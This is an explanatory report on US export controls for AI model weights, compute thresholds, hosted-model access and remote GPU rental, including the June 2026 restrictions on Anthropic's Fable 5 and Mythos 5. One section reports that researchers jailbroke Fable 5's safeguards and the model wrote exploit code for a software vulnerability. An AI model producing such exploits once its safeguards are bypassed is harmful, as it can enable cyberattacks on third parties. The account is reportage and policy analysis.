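By this formula, training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion pieces of text takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 40 trillion takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is over.

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, which can pass on the first model's abilities using little compute. BIS made it harder to stay under the threshold this way. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent training it too. For example, a developer might train a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, half of them on text from a closed model that had taken 9 × 10^25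 to train. The total would be at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the entry would cover the small model.

Covered weights needed an export licence for every destination, even Canada. The review policy depended on where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. BIS applied a presumption of approval to companies from 18 places, including Japan, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten of the EU's 27 members. Companies from anywhere else, such as Poland, Israel or India, faced a presumption of denial.

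The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified this strictness by citing how easily weights spread. Anyone who steals the file can immediately copy it and send it around the world, and a terrorist group that obtained it might keep the model's abilities permanently. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. BIS put no new restrictions on hosted access, so that foreign customers could keep using the same models over the internet.

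The entry could also have required developers to get export licences for their own foreign staff, because revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). BIS exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed places, so most American laboratories did not need these licences.

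### Open models and models built on them

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

BIS also excluded closed models that were weaker than the best open model, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. This exclusion depended on B, the estimated number of operations needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. A closed model trained with fewer than B operations was outside the entry, so the effective threshold was 10^26 operations or B, whichever was higher. Better training methods could not lower B once it was set, but a stronger open model could raise it. A developer could rely on official guidance about B, if there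 was any, or ask BIS for a classification.

Some companies take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry excluded such a model unless the extra training went over a limit:

limit = 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of B, whichever is higher

The figures in the formula come from the published entry, which had legal force. An early summary on Mondaq gave different figures, 10^25 operations or 10%, and BIS's introduction to the rule gave 2 × 10^25 or 25%.

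The percentage applied to B, not to the training of the open model that the company started from. Since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26, the limit was always a quarter of the effective threshold.

Suppose the best open model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, but the most efficient published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26. B is then 2 × 10^26, and the limit on extra training is 5 × 10^25 operations.

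- **Outside the control:** A company trains the open model for another 3 × 10^25 operations. The total, 2.7 × 10^26, is above the effective threshold, but the extra training is within the limit.
- **Inside the control:** A second company adds 5.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 2.95 × 10^26. The extra training is over the limit, so the weights need an export licence for every destination.

If the 25% had applied to the open model's own training, the limit would have been 6 × 10^25 operations, and the second company's model would have been outside the control too. Most fine-tuning uses far too little computation to reach the limit. The code checker's add-on would have been far below it if the seller had built it on an open model.

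The outcome would have been less clear if the seller had built the add-on on a closed model above the threshold. The add-on contains few weights and takes little training, but BIS counted all the training behind a model and did not explain how to treat an add-on sold as a separate file.

### Weights trained in other countries

Weights that a French company trains in France would usually be outside the EAR, because they contain nothing American. BIS wrote a special direct product rule to cover them. The rule treated a data centre as a factory, with chips and servers as its major components. If that equipment was subject to the EAR and on certain parts of the control list, any 4E091 weights it produced outside the United States were also subject to the EAR, whatever their destination.

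This depended on another direct product rule, which already made many advanced foreign-made chips subject to the EAR because their makers had used American technology. American control could therefore pass from chip-design software to a chip made in Taiwan, and from the chip to weights trained in France. A French company would have needed an American export licence to sell those weights to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would presumably have refused it. The weights remained controlled even if the company trained them further on uncontrolled hardware or quantised them (stored each weight less precisely to shrink the model).

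BIS was also concerned that a foreign-owned customer of an American cloud company could train a model in the United States and then send the weights home. It added a red flag for cloud companies that helped to train a covered model for a customer from outside the 18 places. The cloud company had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for an export licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

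### The AIA and LPP exceptions

The Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only licence exception for 4E091 weights. It let companies from the 18 listed places receive the weights in any country except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. It also covered chips, under different conditions.

The weights had to stay in a secure facility. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the amendments, includes the security conditions, which companies had until January 2026 to meet. Among them were:

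- security in line with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, with a yearly outside assessment;
- no windows in the main server areas, and either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response;
- storage on devices that held no other organisation's data;
- vetting of staff and a programme to detect insider threats;
- limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights.

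The last condition was stricter for any connection fast enough to extract the weights in six months or less, which for a one-terabyte file means about 63 kilobytes a second. Such a connection could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that returns only the model's answers.

A large cloud company could plausibly have met these conditions, but the Norwegian accounting company could not. If the code checker had used a closed model above the threshold, the seller would have needed an export licence to send the accountants the weights. BIS would probably have granted the licence, since Norway was one of the 18 places.

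For large orders of chips under AIA, the seller had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer. Transfers of weights had no similar requirement, so an eligible company could have received a very powerful model without BIS reviewing the transfer or necessarily knowing about it.

Low Processing Performance, or LPP, applied only to chips. It allowed each buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries to receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, if its headquarters and ultimate parent were outside them too. That is about 1,680 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each. BIS set the limit well below what a company would need to train one of the most advanced models. The buyer had to certify that its purchases from all suppliers stayed within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within thirty days of the export.

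### How the entry ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains this correctly, although its title implies that BIS had already rescinded the rule.

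4E091 was part of the regulations until November 2026. BIS had announced the rescission only in a press release, which does not change the text of a regulation. Other accounts treat that announcement as the end of the rule. Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that BIS had rescinded it the week before, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) dated the rescission to 2025. The mistake is understandable, because the press release had "Announces Rescission" in its title. The web version said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

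The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement a year later. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has sixty days to reject it by a special procedure. The Commerce Department argued that its press release was not a final decision and only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

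GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, published on 12 May 2026. It concluded that the instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress, because the instruction was definite, applied to everyone and in practice freed companies from their duties. This reasoning did not apply to the planned rescission, which the department had not yet carried out. GAO also stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finished rescinding it. The decision did not require BIS to start enforcing the rule, and a copy of the regulations on eCFR from August 2026 still contained the AIA exception.

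For about eighteen months, a developer that sent covered weights to a Brazilian company without an export licence would have broken a regulation that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce. A cautious company might still have kept records in case BIS later decided to enforce it. When the Commerce Department decided to control two Anthropic models in June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter instead of reviving the entry.

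BIS finally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule mostly about chips and data centres. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also removed the direct product rule for weights and the AIA and LPP exceptions. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), which American rules have used since Executive Order 14434. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

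### Is training compute a good test?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model could do. It cited research showing that models with the same architecture tend to perform better when trained with more compute, and noted that developers set a compute budget before they start. A developer can therefore usually tell in advance whether its model will cross a threshold, but may not discover a dangerous ability until the model is finished.

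A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve little. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier, and wanted time to study each generation before its weights spread.

The test's main weakness is that compute is only loosely related to danger. BIS acknowledged that private improvements in training methods let some developers get more ability from the same number of operations. As methods improve, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. A specialised model may also be dangerous at a much smaller size. BIS's example, a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps non-experts make weapons, might use far fewer than 10^26 operations. The count also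 stops when training ends, so it does not capture any ability a model gains by spending longer on each answer.

The control also had practical problems. An official can't work out from a weights file how many operations were used to train the model, so BIS would have depended on the developer's records. Even an honest developer might not have known the total. If it trained its model on the outputs of a competitor's closed model, it might have had to count the operations used to train that model too, and the competitor may never have disclosed that number.

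Comparing closed models with the best open one kept BIS from restricting abilities that anyone could download, but it also let foreign developers affect the scope of an American control. If a Chinese company published a stronger model, B could rise and free some American closed models from the entry. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. If BIS had been enforcing the entry, the entry would probably have covered a new American model for months rather than years.

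A delay of a few months can still be useful if developers and governments use it to fix security flaws or prepare for misuse. But the benefit is much smaller than that of keeping a model from rivals permanently, and it depends on open models staying behind closed ones.

Compute seems more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which ones are dangerous. A compute threshold could, for instance, trigger tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, with a separate route for small specialised models. Such tests would be slower than counting operations and easier to dispute, and developers would have less certainty in advance. In 2025, BIS said it would consider better measures of model ability as they became available.

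### What governs a weights file now

An American developer's unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR after the removal of 4E091, normally as EAR99 unless another entry covers their content. The table compares the rules for a closed American model above the old threshold, assuming that no other entry covers it and BIS has not sent the developer a letter about it.

| Recipient of the weights | Under 4E091, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
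|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company in Norway | No export licence if storage met the AIA conditions | Usually no export licence |
| Brazilian company | Export licence, with a presumption of denial | Usually no export licence |
| Private Chinese company on no restricted list | Export licence, with a presumption of denial | No export licence unless an end-use or end-user control applies |
| Company on the Entity List for all items | Export licence | Export licence |
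| Everyone, through publication | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The seller still has to consider the end-use controls in every case and generally needs an export licence for destinations such as Cuba and Iran. Export licences for other items can also restrict weights, as licences to export AI chips to China do under the January 2026 rule.

The change is larger for foreign developers. The general direct product rule applies only to items on the control list, so it does not cover unlisted weights just because a company trained them on American chips. The French company can now usually sell its model to the Brazilian bank without a US license. It still has to check whether the special direct product rules for certain buyers and countries apply, and whether the model contains controlled American content.

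BIS can also require an export licence for one developer's weights by "is informed" letter, whatever the number of training operations.

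## Whether using a hosted AI model counts as an export

Most customers of the leading AI developers use hosted models and never receive the weights. For years BIS told companies that letting foreign customers use hosted software was not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated such use as an export for two of Anthropic's models, then dropped the requirement eighteen days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

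### Cloud services before 2026

BIS developed its position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies that ask how the EAR apply to their business.

In the first opinion, from January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered companies that let customers run programs on their computers over the internet. It concluded that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider isn't sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. Sending a customer an unpublished manual or a program that is subject to the EAR is still an export. A separate control on helping weapons projects still applies to the service itself.

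In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud company makes a deemed export when its foreign administrators see controlled technology that customers have stored on its servers. BIS reasoned that it does not, because the company is not the exporter of its customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that showing controlled technology to a foreign national is a deemed export even if the person showing it is not an exporter in the ordinary sense.

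The closest precedent for a hosted AI model is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014). A company had asked about online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The Bureau concluded that "there is no export of software", since the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. This applied even to some restricted encryption programs, so a foreign government agency that would have needed an export licence to receive a copy could use the program on an American server without one.

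The distinction gave companies a clear rule. DeButts (2014), summarising the three opinions for a law firm's readers, wrote that they completed the explanation of how to offer cloud services abroad without needing export authorisation. But the distinction can seem artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that someone who uses Photoshop on a distant server can do the same things with it as someone who has installed it.

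Officials also wrote in the 2014 opinion that there "may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software. This qualification matters more for AI than it did for photo editing, because an AI model can write technical information that the customer didn't have, while ordinary programs mostly return the customer's own data in a new form.

### What "release" means

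Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, letting an Indian engineer in Ohio on a work visa read controlled instructions for casting turbine blades is a deemed export to India.

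A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in speech or writing. For example, a visitor who walks past a finished blade doesn't learn how to cast it. In a 2016 rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology. Being able to open a properly encrypted file isn't a release either if the person can't decrypt it.

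The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A company in Ohio can let an Indian engineer working there run a finished program without making a deemed export, but showing the engineer the program's human-readable source code would count as one. Emailing either version to India is an export.

Someone who uses a hosted model sees neither its source code nor its weights. So on the ordinary reading of these definitions, the provider has not released the model, and only the model's output crosses the border.

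### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards sent most requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to invited partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about this, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

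On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to apply for an individual export licence before providing either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice and covered deemed exports, so it extended to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

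The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its power to send such letters from particular sections of the EAR, each tied to a type of risk. This letter cited § 744.22, on military intelligence. Under that section, BIS can tell a company that specific exports of any item subject to the EAR need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence user or be put to a military-intelligence use. BIS can also announce such a requirement in the Federal Register instead of by private letter. Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

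The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States, but the company suspended both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The 2009 opinion had given cloud providers little reason to build a system for doing so.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could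 produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the requirement for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

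Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

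Anthropic had also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lau and colleagues report that the White House had initially demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's most advanced models, which security experts said might be impossible.

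In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for official testing. These commitments cover products that Anthropic hasn't built yet, whereas an ordinary export licence might limit who can use a particular program. The commitments remained in place after the licence requirement ended.

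### Who could use Mythos 5 afterwards

Published accounts differ on which organisations regained access under the 26 June exemption. DW described them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, which is probably too narrow, because Anthropic referred to infrastructure providers as well as cyber defenders. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lau and colleagues give a similar figure and mention national laboratories. The group was still smaller than in early June, when about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

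*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing in the 30 June letter that an export licence was "no longer required" for either model. This removed the legal barrier but didn't give every user access. Anthropic announced the same day that it had restored Mythos 5 to the American organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government on other domestic and international partners.

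From July, a foreign company needed no export licence to use Mythos 5, but it did need an invitation from Anthropic, which was consulting officials about whom to invite. Officials could therefore keep some influence over the choice of buyers without a formal licence requirement. Semafor reported that they were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

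### What might count as the export

When a foreign customer uses a hosted model, the export could be the weights, access to the running model, or the model's answers. The Commerce Department hasn't published a legal defence of its position, so most of the arguments for it come from outside lawyers.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export controls fit the weights most clearly, since they are the item itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Even that effect depends on whether weights are technology or software, which is unsettled, because a deemed export requires technology or source code. If weights are software other than source code, showing them to a foreign employee in California isn't a deemed export. However, BIS labeled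 them technology in its 2025 list entry, which helps the government's case.

The letter treated access to the model as an export, which is much broader than controlling the weights alone. The best argument for this probably rests on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. If a rival could copy most of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, then giving the rival access might amount to handing over the model.

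The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies with an analogy to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like its source code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model a release. The analogy works well for a foreign student using Fable 5 in Boston, but less well for a user in Oslo, because sending object code abroad is an export. For that user, the provider has to rely on the simpler argument that it hasn't sent the program anywhere.

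Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown, writing for Mondaq, takes the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have this power.

The government might also base an argument on the 2024 rule on software keys, which subjects a key to the same licence requirements as its program. An API key, the string of characters that identifies a customer to a hosted service, also lets someone use a program. Read literally, the rule might require an export licence for the API key whenever the customer would need one for the model. But BIS wrote the rule with product licences for installed software in mind and did not withdraw the 2014 opinion, so applying the rule to API keys would be a surprising way to reverse its position on the cloud.

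The model's answers are easier to treat as exports, because the provider sends them to the user and the EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use another item. Rozenshtein suggests that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack could qualify. The 2014 opinion does not rule this out, since officials accepted that a cloud service might export technology. For example, if Fable 5 gave a user in Brazil unpublished instructions for casting a listed turbine blade, it would be hard to argue that no controlled technology had left the country.

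This theory supports a narrower restriction than the one in the letter. Most answers are not controlled technology, and some, such as a recipe, are not technology at all. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that Lutnick's letter covered the models rather than particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help to develop or use. A rule about answers would also be hard to follow, because neither the provider nor BIS could classify an answer before the model had written it. In practice, the provider would need to filter dangerous subjects, much as Fable 5's safeguards already did.

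A developer might also argue that its model is "published" and therefore outside the EAR. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion. The argument seems weak for a hosted model. A subscription open to anyone can count as publication, but Fable 5's subscribers received only answers, and nobody outside Anthropic could read or pass on the model. Mythos 5 wasn't open to the public. Claiming that offering a model to everyone publishes it also fits badly with the developer's main defence, that using the model reveals nothing about it.

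The older position still seems the better reading of the current EAR. Access to a hosted model is not normally a release of that model, although a particular answer from it may be an export of technology.

For the fictional code checker, the choice between these readings makes little practical difference when the customer is the Norwegian accounting company. Even if access counts as an export, the seller is exporting an EAR99 program to an unlisted company in Norway, which usually needs no export licence. The choice matters for a customer on the Entity List. The seller would need a licence to send that customer a copy of the program, but would need one to let it use the hosted version only if access counts as an export or some other control applies.

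### A worldwide order under a rule about a few countries

Section 744.22 concerns the military-intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2. The letter to Anthropic applied much more broadly, including to civilians such as Norwegian accountants and Canadian programmers. The 2025 letters to chip-design companies were narrower than the Anthropic letter, covering parties in China and Chinese military users abroad.

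The government could answer that § 744.22 also covers the risk of diversion, meaning that an item reaches a forbidden user indirectly. A Chinese intelligence agency could open an account through a front company in almost any country, and Anthropic couldn't easily detect it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require an export licence for every foreign person. § 744.22 also refers to "specific exports", a phrase that is hard to apply to all exports of a product to anyone, anywhere.

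The worldwide scope may reflect the choice of law rather than a judgement about foreigners. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem quickly and that export control was the only tool immediately available. Export law separates foreign users from American ones, but a jailbreak works equally well for both. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

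Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the other legal ground in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology, and whether officials had compared the models with others on the market, including open-weight ones.

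Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The other departments that review export licence applications don't have to agree formally before BIS sends an "is informed" letter. This is a reasonable account of § 744.22, but it doesn't fully answer the House members' question, which was about the process for emerging technologies under § 4817. The government may have to argue that § 744.22 was sufficient by itself, despite the mismatch over countries.

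Kessler also denied that BIS had acted on a phone call from Amazon, and said it had relied on an evaluation of the models' risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. So officials may have examined these models more closely than most software in a licence application. They haven't published the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether it supported a control on every foreign user.

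Other legal powers would have been no better suited to controlling hosted access. The 2025 list entry for weights did not restrict it. Treasury sanctions can cover cloud services, as they do for Russia, but the statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic is not a party to the suit. Legion had built its product with Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement.

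Legion argues that the directive exceeds the Commerce Department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and also that the models are informational materials. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. This is only a product licence, but it may help Legion show that the directive harmed it, as a plaintiff must before a court will hear its case.

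The facts would make a good test of the 2014 opinion, because Legion's programmers were using an American server from another country. But the government withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled as of early December 2026. American courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, but they sometimes continue if the government could easily do the same thing again. Lutnick explicitly reserved the right to do so, which would help Legion. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Business Standard that the government could take the same action against another company, such as OpenAI.

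### Reviewing the model before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had taken a different approach in an executive order, which asked developers of the most advanced models to voluntarily let the government examine them up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified process for testing the models' abilities, and Axios reports an August deadline for a formal process. Developers and officials could also agree on "trusted partners" to receive a model early. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

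This kind of review starts with the item rather than the buyer. Officials would test what the model can do before its public release, so the review wouldn't depend on whether later access counts as an export.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of the approach. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released a preview of the model to a small group of partners. It had shown the government the model's capabilities and limited the release at the government's request, with no export licence requirement involved. News reports described the partners as approved or vetted by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step before a wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a leaked memo that the company wanted a more "sustainable" approach for future models.

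Officials may restrict a model after its release even if the government tested it beforehand. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed the export control. When the department lifted it, Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No regulation at the time required such approval for a hosted model.

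Officials also need a standard for interpreting test results. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. Under the first, officials would restrict a model only if it adds significantly to what adversaries can already do with other tools. Under the second, they would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models are widely available. Fable 5 would have avoided restriction under the first standard but might have been restricted under the second, if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate.

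Hoefer takes the broader test seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This is a good argument about weights, which a recipient can copy forever, but it is weaker for hosted access, because the provider can turn the model off, as Anthropic did within hours. Some harm would remain, since users keep the answers they already have and could use them for distillation. Still, officials have more time to find out whether a reported danger is real if the provider can withdraw the model quickly.

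The review may also not be entirely voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

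## When services are controlled, from rented computing power to technical help

The EAR apply to items, and a service is not an item. Suppose an American engineer spends a month in Shenzhen helping a company train an AI model, using published methods and the company's own computers. The engineer might not export anything, because no entry on the control list covers a person's work. BIS applied similar reasoning to rented computing power in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing.

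Governments can also control services by restricting the equipment a provider needs, as the US rule of November 2026 on AI chips does. They can restrict what their own citizens and companies may do for certain foreign customers, or use sanctions law to ban a service by name.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

A Chinese company needs an export licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips, but for several years it could apparently rent them in another country without one. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

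The new rule, published at 91 FR 74970, added § 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier of advanced AI chips, or of servers containing them, now needs an export licence if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exception is available.

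BIS controls the chips used in a rental but does not call the rental an export. The chips remain subject to the EAR abroad, and the EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. A data centre in Japan that bought its chips for Japanese customers may therefore need an export licence before it rents them to a Chinese customer, even though the chips do not move. WilmerHale point out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn their customers about this requirement.

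BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its peak speed:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 standard servers, to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. Four 72-chip racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 are also enough.

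This is a small amount of computing power for training an advanced model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the former list entry for model weights. The rule therefore also affects customers who want to train much smaller models or run existing ones.

TPP measures speed rather than the total work done. Read literally, the rule covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon, but not one that rents 700 for five years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

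An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centres" together if a network lets them share work as a single system, and a digital link is enough. It also seems to combine the access of all covered companies, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

### Checking the customer's customers

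A chip seller usually knows which data centre is buying, but not who will rent the chips. Under the new rule, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

Under the ordinary guidance on red flags, a seller can often rely on what its buyer says. But if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the problem before shipping.

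The checks sometimes have to cover the customer's own clients. Holland & Knight report that BIS counts computing power rented by a customer from outside the D:5 countries if that customer trains or helps to train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. For example, a Singaporean start-up might rent 800 H100s in Japan to fine-tune a model for a company in Shanghai. A chip seller that knows about the arrangement may need an export licence even though the start-up has no Chinese owner.

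The rule mostly concerns who uses the chips, and officials don't have to examine the model that a customer trains. The main exception concerns commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. A data centre can provide a Chinese company with unlimited computing power for such a system if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The company must have designed the system only for this purpose and use it for nothing else, and the system must not generate new content. These conditions could be hard to check, because the same chips can train a chatbot and an operator doesn't necessarily see what its customers run.

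Data centres that were already renting significant computing power to D:5 companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get an export licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

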